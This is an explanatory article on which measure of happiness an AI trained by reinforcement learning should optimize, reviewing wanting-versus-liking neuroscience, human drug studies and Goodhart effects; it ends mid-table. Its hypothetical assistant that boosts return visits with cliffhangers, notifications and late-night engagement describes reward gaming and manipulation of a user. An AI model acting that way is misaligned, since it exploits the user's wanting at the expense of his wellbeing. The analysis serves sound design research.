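# Choosing a measure of happiness for an AI to optimize when wanting and liking come apart

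## Wanting, liking and the idea of a happiness proxy

A happiness proxy is an observable measure used in place of a person's happiness, which no instrument records directly. Economists, employers and app developers have long used such proxies, from survey answers to hours of use. The choice of proxy matters more when an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts on it, because the system searches for whatever raises the number. The choice is also harder because the motivation to pursue a reward (wanting) and the pleasure of receiving it (liking) depend on partly separate brain systems, so two proxies that seem interchangeable may measure different things.

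A company might build a conversational assistant for a man who lives alone, and use reinforcement learning to train it to make him happy. In this method, software tries different behaviours and training strengthens the ones that earn a high numerical score, so the company has to choose what to score. It could ask the man to rate each conversation, or count how often he comes back and how long he stays. With his permission, a camera could record his face, and a watch could record his pulse and the electrical conductance of his skin. In a laboratory, a scanner could record his brain activity. These measures are all proxies for his happiness. They tend to rise when he is happy, but they can also rise for other reasons. He may return because he has little else to do in the evenings, or give five stars out of politeness.

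How much those other reasons matter depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard the system searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the company settles on return visits. An assistant that compares two greetings and keeps the one that brings the man back more often will probably keep the friendlier one. An assistant that can try thousands of tactics over several months may learn to break off a story halfway and promise the rest tomorrow. The man then returns more often but enjoys his evenings no more than before, perhaps less. This is a Goodhart effect, in which the link between a proxy and its target weakens or reverses once someone optimizes the proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Return visits may have tracked the man's enjoyment quite well across everything the assistant did before training, but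 training then moved the assistant towards behaviour for which nobody had checked the link.

A better count of the man's visits may not solve the problem, because research on reward suggests that people can return to something without enjoying it. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) divides reward into three components. Wanting, technically called incentive salience, is the motivational pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. Liking is the pleasure reaction to the reward when it arrives. Learning updates predictions about which cues and actions lead to reward. Wanting tends to dominate while a person or animal is seeking a reward and liking while they are consuming it, but learning continues throughout. The three mostly occur together in daily life, which is why ordinary language hardly separates them.

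Liking can mean a conscious feeling of pleasure, or a reaction that can be measured in the face or the brain, whether or not any feeling goes with it. Wanting, in the sense of incentive salience, is narrower than the ordinary verb, because it does not cover a considered plan or a judgement that something would be good. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (Berridge and Robinson, 2016) gives the example of a recovering addict who sincerely desires to abstain but relapses on meeting a cue for the drug. He has a considered desire to abstain and a strong wanting for the drug at the same time.

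### How animal experiments separated wanting from liking

Through the 1980s and 1990s, most neuroscientists who studied reward thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward circuits, was a source of pleasure, and many still did in the 2000s. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he believed it too, until his own group's experiments in the late 1980s changed his mind. The best-known version of this view came from the neuroscientist Roy Wise. Drugs that block dopamine receptors made animals gradually stop working for food, much as they do when the food stops coming, and Wise inferred that the food had lost its pleasure. But he and others had observed only how much the animals chose, pursued, worked for and ate. Berridge and Robinson explain that researchers took these behaviors as signs of pleasure because they assumed that wanting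 was proportional to liking. The field was in effect using effort as a proxy for pleasure, and for years it had no independent measure of pleasure to check it against.

The taste reactivity test measures liking from an animal's reactions to a taste, much as parents watch a baby's face to see whether the baby enjoys a new food. Sweet tastes make newborn infants relax their faces and lick their lips, while bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice show related movements. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) describes a current version of the procedure. A thin tube delivers one millilitre of weak sugar solution into a rat's mouth over one minute while a camera films its face from below using a mirror. Scorers go through the video frame by frame, counting rhythmic tongue protrusions, sideways tongue protrusions and paw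 licks as pleasure reactions, and gapes, head shakes, face washes, forelimb flails and chin rubs as disgust. They group the movements into bins so that common ones do not outweigh rare ones. Because the sugar arrives whatever the rat does, the score does not depend on the rat's willingness to seek food.

Berridge and Kringelbach argue that these movements are more than simple reflexes to sugar, because the same taste draws different reactions depending on the animal's state and history. Hunger, satiety and learned aversions all change the response, and structures in the forebrain control it. They also point out that when researchers suppress dopamine, a rat's pattern of licking at a spout changes as if the sugar had been diluted, but its facial reactions to sugar stay the same. Even a measure taken during eating can therefore reflect motivation rather than pleasure.

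Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, used this test on rats that had lost up to 99 percent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, two regions central to reward, after a toxin destroyed their dopamine neurons. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and starve unless they are fed artificially. They nevertheless showed normal pleasure reactions to sugar and normal disgust at bitter quinine, although under the old theory sugar should no longer have given them pleasure.

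Two further experiments in the same study tested whether the lesion had left only a fixed reflex. In one, the rats went through taste aversion training, which teaches an animal to associate a taste with illness, and they came to react with disgust to a sweet taste they had liked before. In the other, they received diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more palatable without acting through dopamine, and their pleasure reactions increased as they would in an intact animal. The rats' reactions could therefore still change in both directions, even though the rats had no inclination to go and get the sugar.

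Normal liking without dopamine leaves open whether extra dopamine increases liking, but experiments found that it did not. Berridge and Robinson report that electrically stimulating the dopamine system made rats want to eat four times as much without increasing their pleasure reactions. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (Peciña, Cagniard, Berridge and colleagues, 2003) describes mice genetically altered to have only a tenth of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between neurons, which left 70 percent more dopamine there. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, these mice left the start box sooner than normal mice, paused less, resisted distractions better and took a more direct path. They also ate and drank more. Their facial reactions to the sugar were no stronger than those of normal mice, so effort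 would have been a misleading measure of how much they enjoyed it.

Learning is less clearly separate from wanting and liking. The rats without dopamine learned a new dislike perfectly well, which suggests that this kind of learning does not need dopamine. But the mice with extra dopamine mastered the runway in fewer trials, and Peciña and colleagues conclude that the extra dopamine helped both wanting and learning. The distinction between wanting and liking is better supported, and it matters most for choosing a happiness measure.

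In an experiment with salt, rats even wanted something they had never liked. Berridge describes how the rats learned to associate a metal lever with a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The taste disgusted them, and they shrank from the lever. Experimenters then used drugs to put the rats into a state of severe sodium shortage, which they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled and licked it, before they had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Because their past experience of the salt was uniformly bad, no memory of pleasure can explain the attraction, which the cue and the bodily state produced together.

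Wanting of this kind also comes in bursts. Berridge reports that after an amphetamine injection kept rats' dopamine high for an hour, their efforts surged only when a reward cue appeared and subsided within a minute or so of its disappearance. A phone that lights up to announce a message is an inexact analogy, but it shows why someone who controls the cues may be able to raise wanting without changing the reward.

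All of this rests on the reactions of rodents, and some researchers doubt that such reactions reveal anything about feeling. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, that spoken reports are the best evidence for one, and that animals may well react without feeling anything. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain of another adult's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. His more persuasive point is that human studies found the same separation between wanting and liking about a decade after the rat studies. Drugs that suppress dopamine lowered people's reported desire for more of a food or drug but did not change their pleasure ratings. That agreement makes it hard to dismiss the separation as a peculiarity of rats' facial reactions. It does not show that a facial reaction and a felt pleasure always occur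 together, and Berridge himself thinks that they sometimes do not.

### The small sites that amplify pleasure

To find what generates pleasure if dopamine does not, researchers injected tiny amounts of various drugs at many points in the rat brain and watched for changes in the reaction to sugar. They found a handful of places, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right chemical makes the pleasure reaction two or three times as strong. The effective chemicals include opioids and endocannabinoids, the brain's own counterparts of heroin and marijuana, and a signalling molecule called orexin. Dopamine never has this effect, even inside a hotspot. These signals may also depend on one another. According to *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (2018), an endocannabinoid can enhance the reaction to sugar only if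 the brain's own opioid signals are working at the same time.

A hotspot in a rat's brain is about one cubic millimetre. Known hotspots lie in the nucleus accumbens, the nearby ventral pallidum, two regions of the cortex and the brainstem. Murata and Berridge identified another in the olfactory tubercle, a structure at the base of the forebrain. Three drugs increased the pleasure reaction to sugar in the part nearer the midline, but none did in the part further out, where an opioid slightly reduced it. The drugs produced no pleasure reactions before the sugar arrived, so the site seems to amplify pleasant sensations rather than create them. This fits Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting*, which describes pleasure as a gloss that the brain adds to a sensation.

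*Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* summarizes a mapping study in which Peciña and Berridge injected the same opioid drug at many points in the medial shell, a subregion of the nucleus accumbens. The drug's effect on liking depended entirely on where it was injected, but its effect on eating did not.

| Site of the injection in the medial shell | Pleasure reaction to sugar | Food eaten |
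|---|---|---|
| Hotspot, towards the front | Threefold increase | Two to eight times the usual amount |
| Coldspot, towards the back | Decrease | Two to eight times the usual amount |
| Everywhere else | No change | Two to eight times the usual amount |

A researcher who recorded only food intake would have judged the drug a success at every site, even though at some sites the animals were eating much more of something they now liked less. This is one of the closest results in this literature to the case of the man and his assistant, where the company sees the visits but not the enjoyment.

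Berridge concludes from such maps that the circuits for liking are smaller and more fragile than those for wanting. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens takes up about a tenth of that structure, and the rest can produce intense wanting but no extra liking. The liking circuits are fragile partly because only a few chemicals increase liking and partly because the hotspots depend on one another. Stimulating one hotspot normally activates others. If experimenters stimulate one and suppress another at the same time, the increase in liking disappears, but an increase in wanting may remain. Berridge suggests that this may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires.

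Increases in pleasure above the normal level are easily disrupted, but normal pleasure is harder to abolish. Ordinary pleasure reactions survived the loss of nearly all dopamine, and Berridge and Robinson know of only one place, in the ventral pallidum, where a small lesion abolishes normal pleasure and turns the reaction to sugar into disgust. The evidence is also limited, since the maps rest mainly on sweet tastes in rats and most come from Berridge's own laboratory. The figure of about a cubic centimetre for a human hotspot is extrapolated from the relative size of rat and human brains. Brain imaging suggests that food, music, friendship and other pleasures activate overlapping regions in people, which gives Berridge and Kringelbach some reason to generalize from sugar, although they acknowledge that activity in a region does not prove that the region causes the pleasure.

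With those reservations, the asymmetry matters for anyone who sets a system to optimize a proxy. If there are many ways to make a person want something more and relatively few ways to make them like it more, a system that searches hard for extra visits, clicks or purchases is more likely to find ways to increase wanting. This does not strictly follow from the rat experiments, because an assistant works through words and pictures rather than injections, but it is a reasonable expectation that a designer can test.

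### Whether an AI should maximize pleasure

In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the writer Luke Muehlhauser argued against the obvious response of aiming at liking alone and treating wanting as a distraction. He disputed both the belief that people act only for pleasure and a proposal some people had put to him, that a superintelligent machine would be safe if its programmers told it to maximize pleasure.

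Muehlhauser begins with a variant of Robert Nozick's experience machine. Neuroscientists offer to connect you to a device that will give you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of a very long life, then launch you into deep space where nobody can interfere. Most people decline because they want more than pleasure, such as to travel and to see the people they love do well. Muehlhauser grants that people can misread their own desires in such cases, so he also draws on neuroscience. Extra dopamine makes animals work harder for a reward without liking it more, and rats deprived of salt want it before they have ever enjoyed it. He concludes that people desire more than pleasure, and that an AI built to maximize pleasure would leave out much of what they care about.

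Many of the commenters on Muehlhauser's post accepted the experimental findings but not the conclusion he drew from them. One laid out the argument he seemed to be attacking: people desire only pleasure for its own sake, an AI should maximize whatever people desire for its own sake, and so it should maximize pleasure. The experiments count against the first premise. But someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself doesn't need that premise, since they can accept that people also pursue other things. Another commenter compared the experiments to a child wanting to put a hand in the fire, and argued that people often want things by mistake but "it is not possible to like something by mistake". On this view, the fact that wanting and liking can differ explains what motivates us but doesn't settle what is good for us. For example, a smoker who hates smoking and cannot stop is hardly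 evidence that cigarettes have some value apart from pleasure.

This reply seems correct about the neuroscience, and Berridge's own terminology strengthens it. The experiments concern incentive salience, the pull that a cue exerts. The wish to see one's children do well is a considered desire, and the behaviour of a rat at a lever does not show whether such a desire has the same standing as that pull. Muehlhauser's case therefore rests mainly on the experience machine, about which the commenters disagreed. One cited research that attributes the usual refusal to a preference for the status quo, along with a study in which a slight majority of people who imagined that they were already in a simulation chose to stay. Another answered with a harder case, in which a machine kills a man's children, erases his memory of it and gives him pleasure by telling him that they are thriving. A man who understood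 the offer would refuse it, and the reason does not appear to be mere attachment to the familiar.

Another objection was that the machine in the thought experiment is too crude. If people want a sense of striving and discovery as well as pleasure, a better machine could stimulate wanting and learning along with liking. This would answer the complaint that a life of pure pleasure leaves out two of the three components of reward. It would not help the man whose children are dead, because what he cares about lies outside his brain, and stimulating his brain can't bring them back. Before choosing a proxy, a designer has to decide what happiness means, including whether it covers things outside a person's brain.

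Despite their dispute, neither camp has much reason to let an AI maximize wanting. Wanting can rise while pleasure stays flat or falls, so someone who values only pleasure has no reason to maximize it. Someone who agrees with Muehlhauser has little more, since how strongly a cue attracts people is a poor guide to what they would choose on reflection. One commenter worried that people who gave up on maximizing pleasure would move on to the next simple formula and tell the machine to maximize the brain activity that goes with wanting. Muehlhauser replied that he would then write a separate post about that. A company that scores its assistant by return visits may end up with much the same objective, even though it measures behavior rather than brain activity.

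## Matching each measure to wanting, liking or learning

A measure of happiness could stand for at least three things: the pleasure a person feels, the desires they act on, and how satisfactory they judge their life to be. For the man who lives alone, these could differ within a week. He might have his best hour joking with the assistant on Tuesday, spend most evenings going through alarming news with it, and tell his sister on Sunday that he is disappointed with how he lives.

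A designer who chooses pleasure has to add up moments of it and decide how to weigh a short delight against a long, mild contentment. They also have to count a comforting falsehood as a success if the man never finds out.

Counting the desires he acts on can avoid that result, since many of them concern things outside his own mind, such as his sister's health. The designer also doesn't have to decide what is good for him. But if he means to go to bed at eleven and is still talking to the assistant at one, the extra two hours count as a gain. The designer could try to include only the desires the user would endorse on reflection, but a log of the user's choices doesn't show which ones those are.

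An assistant that optimizes for life satisfaction defers to the user's own standards, which may give weight to friendships and achievements that bring little day-to-day pleasure. However, it could also raise the user's reported satisfaction by persuading them to expect less. People's judgements of their whole lives also change slowly, so the assistant would learn little about which of its recent remarks helped.

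Economists and psychologists describe part of this problem by distinguishing decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain of living through the outcome, which is roughly what Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* gives the example of people who decide to have a cigarette although they would be better off without it. Their choice reveals the cigarette's decision utility but not how little good it did them. The article adds that even with an accurate measure of experienced utility, concluding that it is the right thing to promote takes "a separate value judgment".

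A paper on heroin and cocaine, *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)*, pairs liking with experienced utility and wanting with decision utility. Liking and experienced utility match closely, but decision utility is broader than wanting because it also covers choices that follow a considered desire, such as a recovering addict's decision to pay for a clinic. Neither utility covers a person's judgement of his life as a whole, which can be poor even if he has plenty of pleasant evenings and gets most of what he chooses.

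### What each measure mainly tracks

Once the designer has chosen a target, the best measure of it depends on when the company takes the measurement as well as on the instrument. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026), people with and without major depression rated how much they wanted and liked foods, first from a picture and then as they inspected and tasted them. When they saw only the picture, people with depression reported wanting the foods less than the others did, but liking them no less. Participants adjusted their ratings once the food was in front of them. A service that asked people with depression only how much they wanted the food, before it arrived, would have underestimated how much they enjoyed it.

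| Measure | Component it mainly tracks | When it is recorded | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Liking if the question is about the experience, wanting if it is about having more | Before, during or after the reward, but usually after | Wording, memory, politeness and each person's own use of the scale |
| Engagement and choice | Wanting, shaped by earlier learning | Mostly before the reward | Habit and a lack of alternatives |
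| Effort | Wanting | Before the reward | How costly the effort feels, including tiredness and stiffness |
| Facial expression | Liking, if recorded as the reward arrives | During the reward and for a few seconds afterwards | Eating, talking, copying other people's faces, and differences in expressiveness |
| Bodily signals, such as heart rate | None of the three; mainly arousal, meaning how activated the person is | Continuously | Exertion, stress and stimulants |
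| Brain activity | Wanting at the cue; a mixture of liking and learning at receipt | At the cue or at receipt | Overlapping signals, and changes in blood flow unrelated to reward |

These are tendencies, and the confounds can be large. A person may work harder either because the reward attracts them more or because the work bothers them less, which complicates even effort, the measure of wanting that looks cleanest. Hahn, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance*, gave 96 healthy adults 20 milligrams of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another. On each trial, participants could press a key 30 times with an index finger for a dollar, or 100 times with the little finger of the other hand for between $1.24 and $4.21. They knew beforehand whether a completed task had a 12, 50 or 88 percent chance of paying out. They chose the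 hard task more often on the drug than on the placebo.

To find out why, the researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices:

subjective value = R × P^h − k × E

Here R is the reward in dollars, P is the probability of winning it, and E is the effort, set at 1 for the hard task and 0.3 for the easy one. The number h captures how strongly a person responds to probability, and k captures how much effort counts against an option. Suppose h is 1, the hard task pays $3, and both tasks have a 50 percent chance of paying out. If k is 2, the hard task is worth −0.5 and the easy one −0.1, so the person will tend to choose the easy one. If k falls to 1, the values become 0.5 and 0.2, so the person will tend to choose the hard one, although the reward has not changed.

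Methamphetamine lowered k, mainly in people who had chosen the hard task less often before the experiment, and did not change h. Hahn and colleagues conclude that effort became less aversive. But a lower k might also mean that people valued the money more, because the formula has no separate term for how attractive the money seems, and this ambiguity is the basic difficulty with effort as a measure.

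The drug also made people euphoric, but the rise in a person's effort was almost unrelated to the rise in their euphoria (correlation 0.007). This does not directly compare wanting and liking for the same reward, because people worked for money and the euphoria came from the drug. Still, using effort to work out who felt best would have been no better than chance.

The participants' heart rates rose by about 21 beats a minute on the drug and by less than one on the placebo. A watch would have recorded this rise, but exercise or a fright could have caused a similar one. *The pleasure of effort* (2025) used a cardiovascular signal to gauge how hard people were working at mental tasks. That is a reasonable use of such signals, but their link to effort is a reason not to read them as enjoyment.

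Measures of brain activity can also miss a strong feeling. Turton, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Opioidergic modulation of monetary incentive delay fMRI responses*, scanned 24 men during a task in which a cue signals that they can win or lose money depending on how quickly they respond. Researchers often use the striatum's response to such cues as a measure of reward. The men felt much higher after fentanyl, a powerful opioid, than after a placebo, but the striatum's response did not change. Fentanyl instead increased activity in parts of the cortex, including some that help prepare a response to a visual cue. A company that used the striatum's response to measure happiness would have scored fentanyl about the same as the saline placebo. However, the scans measured a reaction to a chance of winning money, which need not reflect how good someone already feels. Fentanyl also slows breathing,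 which alters blood flow in the brain and can affect the fMRI signal.

The timing of a brain response is some guide to what it means. In *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026), the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, responded most clearly to cues for juice, while the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, responded most to whether the juice arrived. This fits a division between wanting and liking, but the researchers did not ask participants how much they enjoyed the juice, so the link to liking rests on earlier studies.

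A response to a reward can reflect learning as well as liking, because when a reward arrives the brain can also register a prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A strong response to juice might mean that it was delicious or that it was a surprise. The response to a cue is ambiguous too. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026) describes the dispute over whether dopamine activity at a cue carries a prediction or a motivational pull. It favours the pull, partly because some animals learn what a cue predicts without showing the shift in dopamine that the prediction account implies.

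No measure in the table isolates learning. Repeated choices reflect learning, as when the man starts opening the assistant earlier in the evening after a run of good conversations, but they also reflect wanting. The components also affect one another. *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning* (2026) found that how hard people work for a reward influences what they learn from it, and that this influence depends partly on dopamine.

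### Ratings, effort and smiles recorded on the same trials

Studies that record only one measure cannot show whether another would have given a different answer. In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) recorded ratings, effort and facial muscle activity on the same trials while drugs interfered with the brain's reward chemistry. Of their 131 healthy volunteers, 42 took amisulpride, which blocks certain dopamine receptors, 44 took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and 45 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what.

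The rewards were sips of milk with different amounts of chocolate flavour, and forearm caresses at different speeds from an experimenter of the same sex. Each person first ranked three versions of each reward. Each trial began with an announcement that one of their two favourites was available. They rated how much they wanted it, then squeezed a handgrip. The closer they came to their maximum force, the more likely they were to get the announced reward instead of their least favourite. They then received a reward and rated how much they liked it. Electrodes on the face measured activity in the corrugator muscle, which draws the brows into a frown, and the zygomaticus muscle, which pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile.

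Amisulpride and naltrexone both reduced effort for food, with average squeezes of 75 and 74 percent of maximum, against about 80 percent in the placebo group. Effort for touch did not differ in this way. Both drug groups also frowned more than the placebo group when the experimenters announced food, which Korb and colleagues interpret as less pleasure in looking forward to it. Facial expressions recorded before a reward may therefore measure something closer to wanting.

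The two drugs seemed to have different effects once the reward arrived. In the placebo group, people smiled more at rewards they rated more highly. This pattern was weaker in the amisulpride group and reversed in the naltrexone group, where people smiled less at the rewards they liked most. This result looks most like the animal findings, in which opioids amplify liking and dopamine does not. However, its p-value was 0.09 after correction for the number of tests, above the significance threshold of 0.05. A second, Bayesian analysis did support a difference between naltrexone and placebo.

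The difference in smiling between the naltrexone and amisulpride groups was not significant either, so the experiment did not firmly establish that the two drugs affect smiling differently. The zygomaticus also tightens in response to very unpleasant things, so more activity for the least-liked rewards might have been a grimace. Korb and colleagues think this unlikely because they gave only pleasant rewards and the groups reported similar amounts of nausea. However, the average liking score for the least-liked rewards was slightly below zero.

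Neither drug changed the ratings of wanting or liking. The ratings did vary with the reward, since the average liking score was 5.0 for people's favourites and 1.8 for their second choices. The drug effects may have been small, or each person may have used the scale relative to their own recent experience. In the second case, someone who enjoys everything slightly less might still give the best milk a five. Ratings would then be better at ranking what one person enjoys than at detecting a general change in how much they enjoy things, which would be a problem for a company that compares users by their average star ratings.

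Facial recordings had a similar weakness for comparing rewards. The smiling muscle was about twice as active when people received milk as when they were caressed, although they rated the two about equally. Drinking presumably moves the muscles around the mouth whether or not the drink is pleasant. Averaging also hid the naltrexone result, because the drug changed how smiling related to liking without changing the total amount of smiling.

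People also smile because someone else is smiling. In *Facial mimicry is not modulated by dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism*, Korb, Clarke and colleagues (2023) showed 130 volunteers on the same drugs videos of faces changing between happy and angry. The volunteers' faces followed the expressions they saw, and neither drug significantly altered this. The researchers call the result preliminary, but it leaves open the possibility that copying a smile is an automatic movement that depends little on pleasure. If so, an assistant with a cheerful animated face might increase the number of smiles without making anyone happier.

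### Whether dopamine means wanting and opioids mean liking

A designer can't reliably use drugs to tell whether a new measure tracks wanting or liking. A measure that falls when dopamine is low may track wanting, but a fall when opioids are blocked doesn't show that it tracks liking. In the 2020 experiment, blocking opioids reduced effort, which reflects wanting, as much as blocking dopamine did. This agrees with animal studies, in which opioids can increase eating at sites where they don't increase pleasure.

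A trial with the same drugs and doses is harder to fit to the rule. In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 116 volunteers who rated 40 everyday items, such as candles and batteries, while in a scanner. They rated how much they wanted to have each item and how much they liked it. The volunteers had seen the actual items beforehand and could win some of them in a game. The average wanting rating was 4.5 with naltrexone and 4.9 with the placebo, a modest but significant difference. The average liking rating was 5.2 in both groups. Amisulpride had no significant effect on either rating.

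Under the simple rule, the opioid blocker should have reduced liking and the dopamine blocker should have reduced wanting, but neither happened. The study's design may partly explain this. Participants rated the items without using them, so a high liking score for a candle probably reflected an opinion about candles more than pleasure from using one. Soutschek and colleagues acknowledge that their liking measure may have been less sensitive for this reason. They also had no ratings from before the volunteers took the drugs, so the groups might have differed from the start. The dopamine blocker, amisulpride, did affect the same volunteers on other tasks later in the session, which suggests that the ratings may have been taken too early or been too insensitive to detect its effect.

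The wanting and liking ratings were also hard to separate, with a correlation of 0.71 across items. When the researchers accounted for this overlap, both ratings correlated with activity in the striatum. A person who gives a product four stars may likewise be reporting some of both wanting and liking.

The closest thing to a replication of the 2020 experiment came from some of the same researchers. In *Effects of dopamine and opioid receptor antagonism on the neural processing* (2024), Massaccesi, Korb and colleagues repeated the task with 89 people in a scanner, without the facial recordings. Ratings again did not change, but this time neither drug significantly reduced effort. The researchers had chosen the sample size with brain activity in mind, and they decline to say whether the drugs really had no effect on effort. Naltrexone did reduce activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex,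 a region involved in judging how pleasant a reward is, while people received their preferred rewards. That supports a link between opioids and liking, but it needs confirming because the effect appeared in a search across the whole brain and not in the separate analysis of regions the team had picked in advance.

Later experiments that tested parts of the question also gave mixed results. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy volunteers amisulpride for a week instead of a single dose. On the simple rule, the drug should have dulled the brain's response while people anticipated money. It had no significant effect on the response during anticipation, but it dulled the response in the caudate, another part of the striatum, when they received the money.

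The volunteers in that study also scored worse on a clinical scale of motivation, pleasure and expression. The paper's summary describes impairments in all three, but only the expression subscale worsened significantly, as the volunteers spoke less and showed less emotion. On video, they could easily have seemed to be enjoying life less. Many also became stiff or restless, and those whose stiffness increased most tended to have the largest increases in symptoms. A drug that affects movement can therefore make both facial expression and handgrip misleading measures.

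Dopamine blockers may affect effort in ways that movement problems don't explain. In *The effects of haloperidol on motor vigour and movement fusion* (2025), haloperidol, a different dopamine blocker, slowed people's reaching movements when they could earn a reward but not when there was none. This suggests a loss of motivation more than general sluggishness. But dopamine doesn't explain every loss of motivation. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) found that patients with both Parkinson's disease and depression turned down more offers of money for physical effort because the money motivated them less, and that their dopamine medication did not correct this.

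The evidence on opioids is equally mixed. In *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, Meier, Eikemo and Leknes (2021) reviewed experiments that gave healthy people drugs acting on mu-opioid receptors, the main target of morphine. In their own laboratory, morphine increased young men's liking for very sweet drinks and the most attractive faces, and the opioid blocker naltrexone reduced it. But at least three studies found that people enjoyed gentle touch as much or more after taking an opioid blocker. *Effects of opioid blockade on taste perception across smoking status* (2025) found no change in how pleasant people rated sweet tastes after taking naltrexone. *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood* (2022) found that morphine changed neither people's effort to obtain caresses nor their facial reactions to them.

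Meier and colleagues point out that much liking remains even when a drug occupies 90 percent or more of these receptors. The effects they reviewed were modest, and samples typically ranged from 10 to 50 people, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. They conclude that opioids fine-tune reward in people alongside other systems, including dopamine, serotonin and endocannabinoids. Brain scans are consistent with this but don't establish causation. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025) found a relation between the number of chills people felt during music and the binding of a tracer to opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens.

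Some of the gap between the rat and human findings comes from the methods. Researchers can inject a drug into a cubic millimetre of a rat's brain, but human volunteers swallow a pill that reaches the whole brain, including sites where opioids might raise liking and sites where they might lower it. Meier and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether people have anything like the rat's hedonic hotspots. The dopamine blocker, amisulpride, can increase dopamine signalling at low doses and reduce it at high ones, and the 400-milligram dose is near the bottom of the range that reduces it. Higher doses carry more risk of movement problems, which would make effort even harder to interpret.

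Human research therefore supports the broad distinction between wanting and liking better than it supports a particular chemical signature for each. A designer has firmer grounds for classifying a measure by what the person has to do, and when, than by which drugs change it. For example, how hard someone squeezes a grip before the milk arrives cannot directly measure their pleasure in drinking it, whatever the chemistry turns out to be.

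Researchers also disagree about how often wanting and liking diverge in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally follows the value of a reward, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, as in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine. If so, the number of visits the man makes may usually be a fair guide to his enjoyment, at least until the company trains the assistant to increase his visits.

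## Predicting how optimization separates the measures

If people usually enjoy what they return to, a company has some justification for scoring its assistant by return visits. Whether training on that score helps the man depends on why his wanting and liking differ, and on what the assistant can try. Training may bring him less enjoyment than the company would expect from the rise in visits, or it may make his evenings worse than before. A few simple models help predict which will happen.

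### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal. They call the simplest one regressional. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the option with the highest score tends to have a large error as well as a high value. Suppose a shop stocks fifty chocolate bars and keeps only the one customers choose most often. That bar probably tastes good and has an unusually attractive wrapper, so people will enjoy it somewhat less than its sales would lead the shop to expect. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) nevertheless describes it as the easiest kind to overcome, because ordinary statistics can estimate how far to discount a high score.

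An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when optimization moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Among people who open the assistant between one and four times a day, those who open it more may well enjoy it more. Someone who opens it sixty times a day may be checking compulsively, and a designer couldn't tell this from ordinary users' data. The relationship can fail because the designer fitted too simple a curve to a limited range, or because the underlying process changes. For wanting and liking, a change in the process is the greater worry if, as some researchers believe, the two diverge mainly when something interferes strongly with dopamine.

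In a causal Goodhart effect, the proxy and the goal normally rise together, but the optimizer raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. A good conversation makes the man enjoy his evening and come back the next day, but a notification at nine o'clock brings him back without improving the conversation. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises grades by altering them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar case from language models. If informative answers also tend to be long, training on a learned quality score may produce longer answers that are no better.

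An adversarial Goodhart effect requires someone else with their own goals. If the assistant recommends games according to how often people return to them, game makers will notice, and some will add daily rewards that lapse when a player misses a day. Players then return more often but enjoy the games less, and the assistant recommends those games above better ones. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version of this the cobra effect, after a story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

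### Picking the most wanted of many options

This example uses invented numbers to isolate the regressional effect. Suppose the assistant can begin the evening in many ways, each with a wanting score and a liking score. Both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.6. If the assistant always picks the option with the highest wanting score, that option's expected liking score is 0.6 times its wanting score.

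| Number of options | Average wanting of the chosen option | Average liking of the chosen option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

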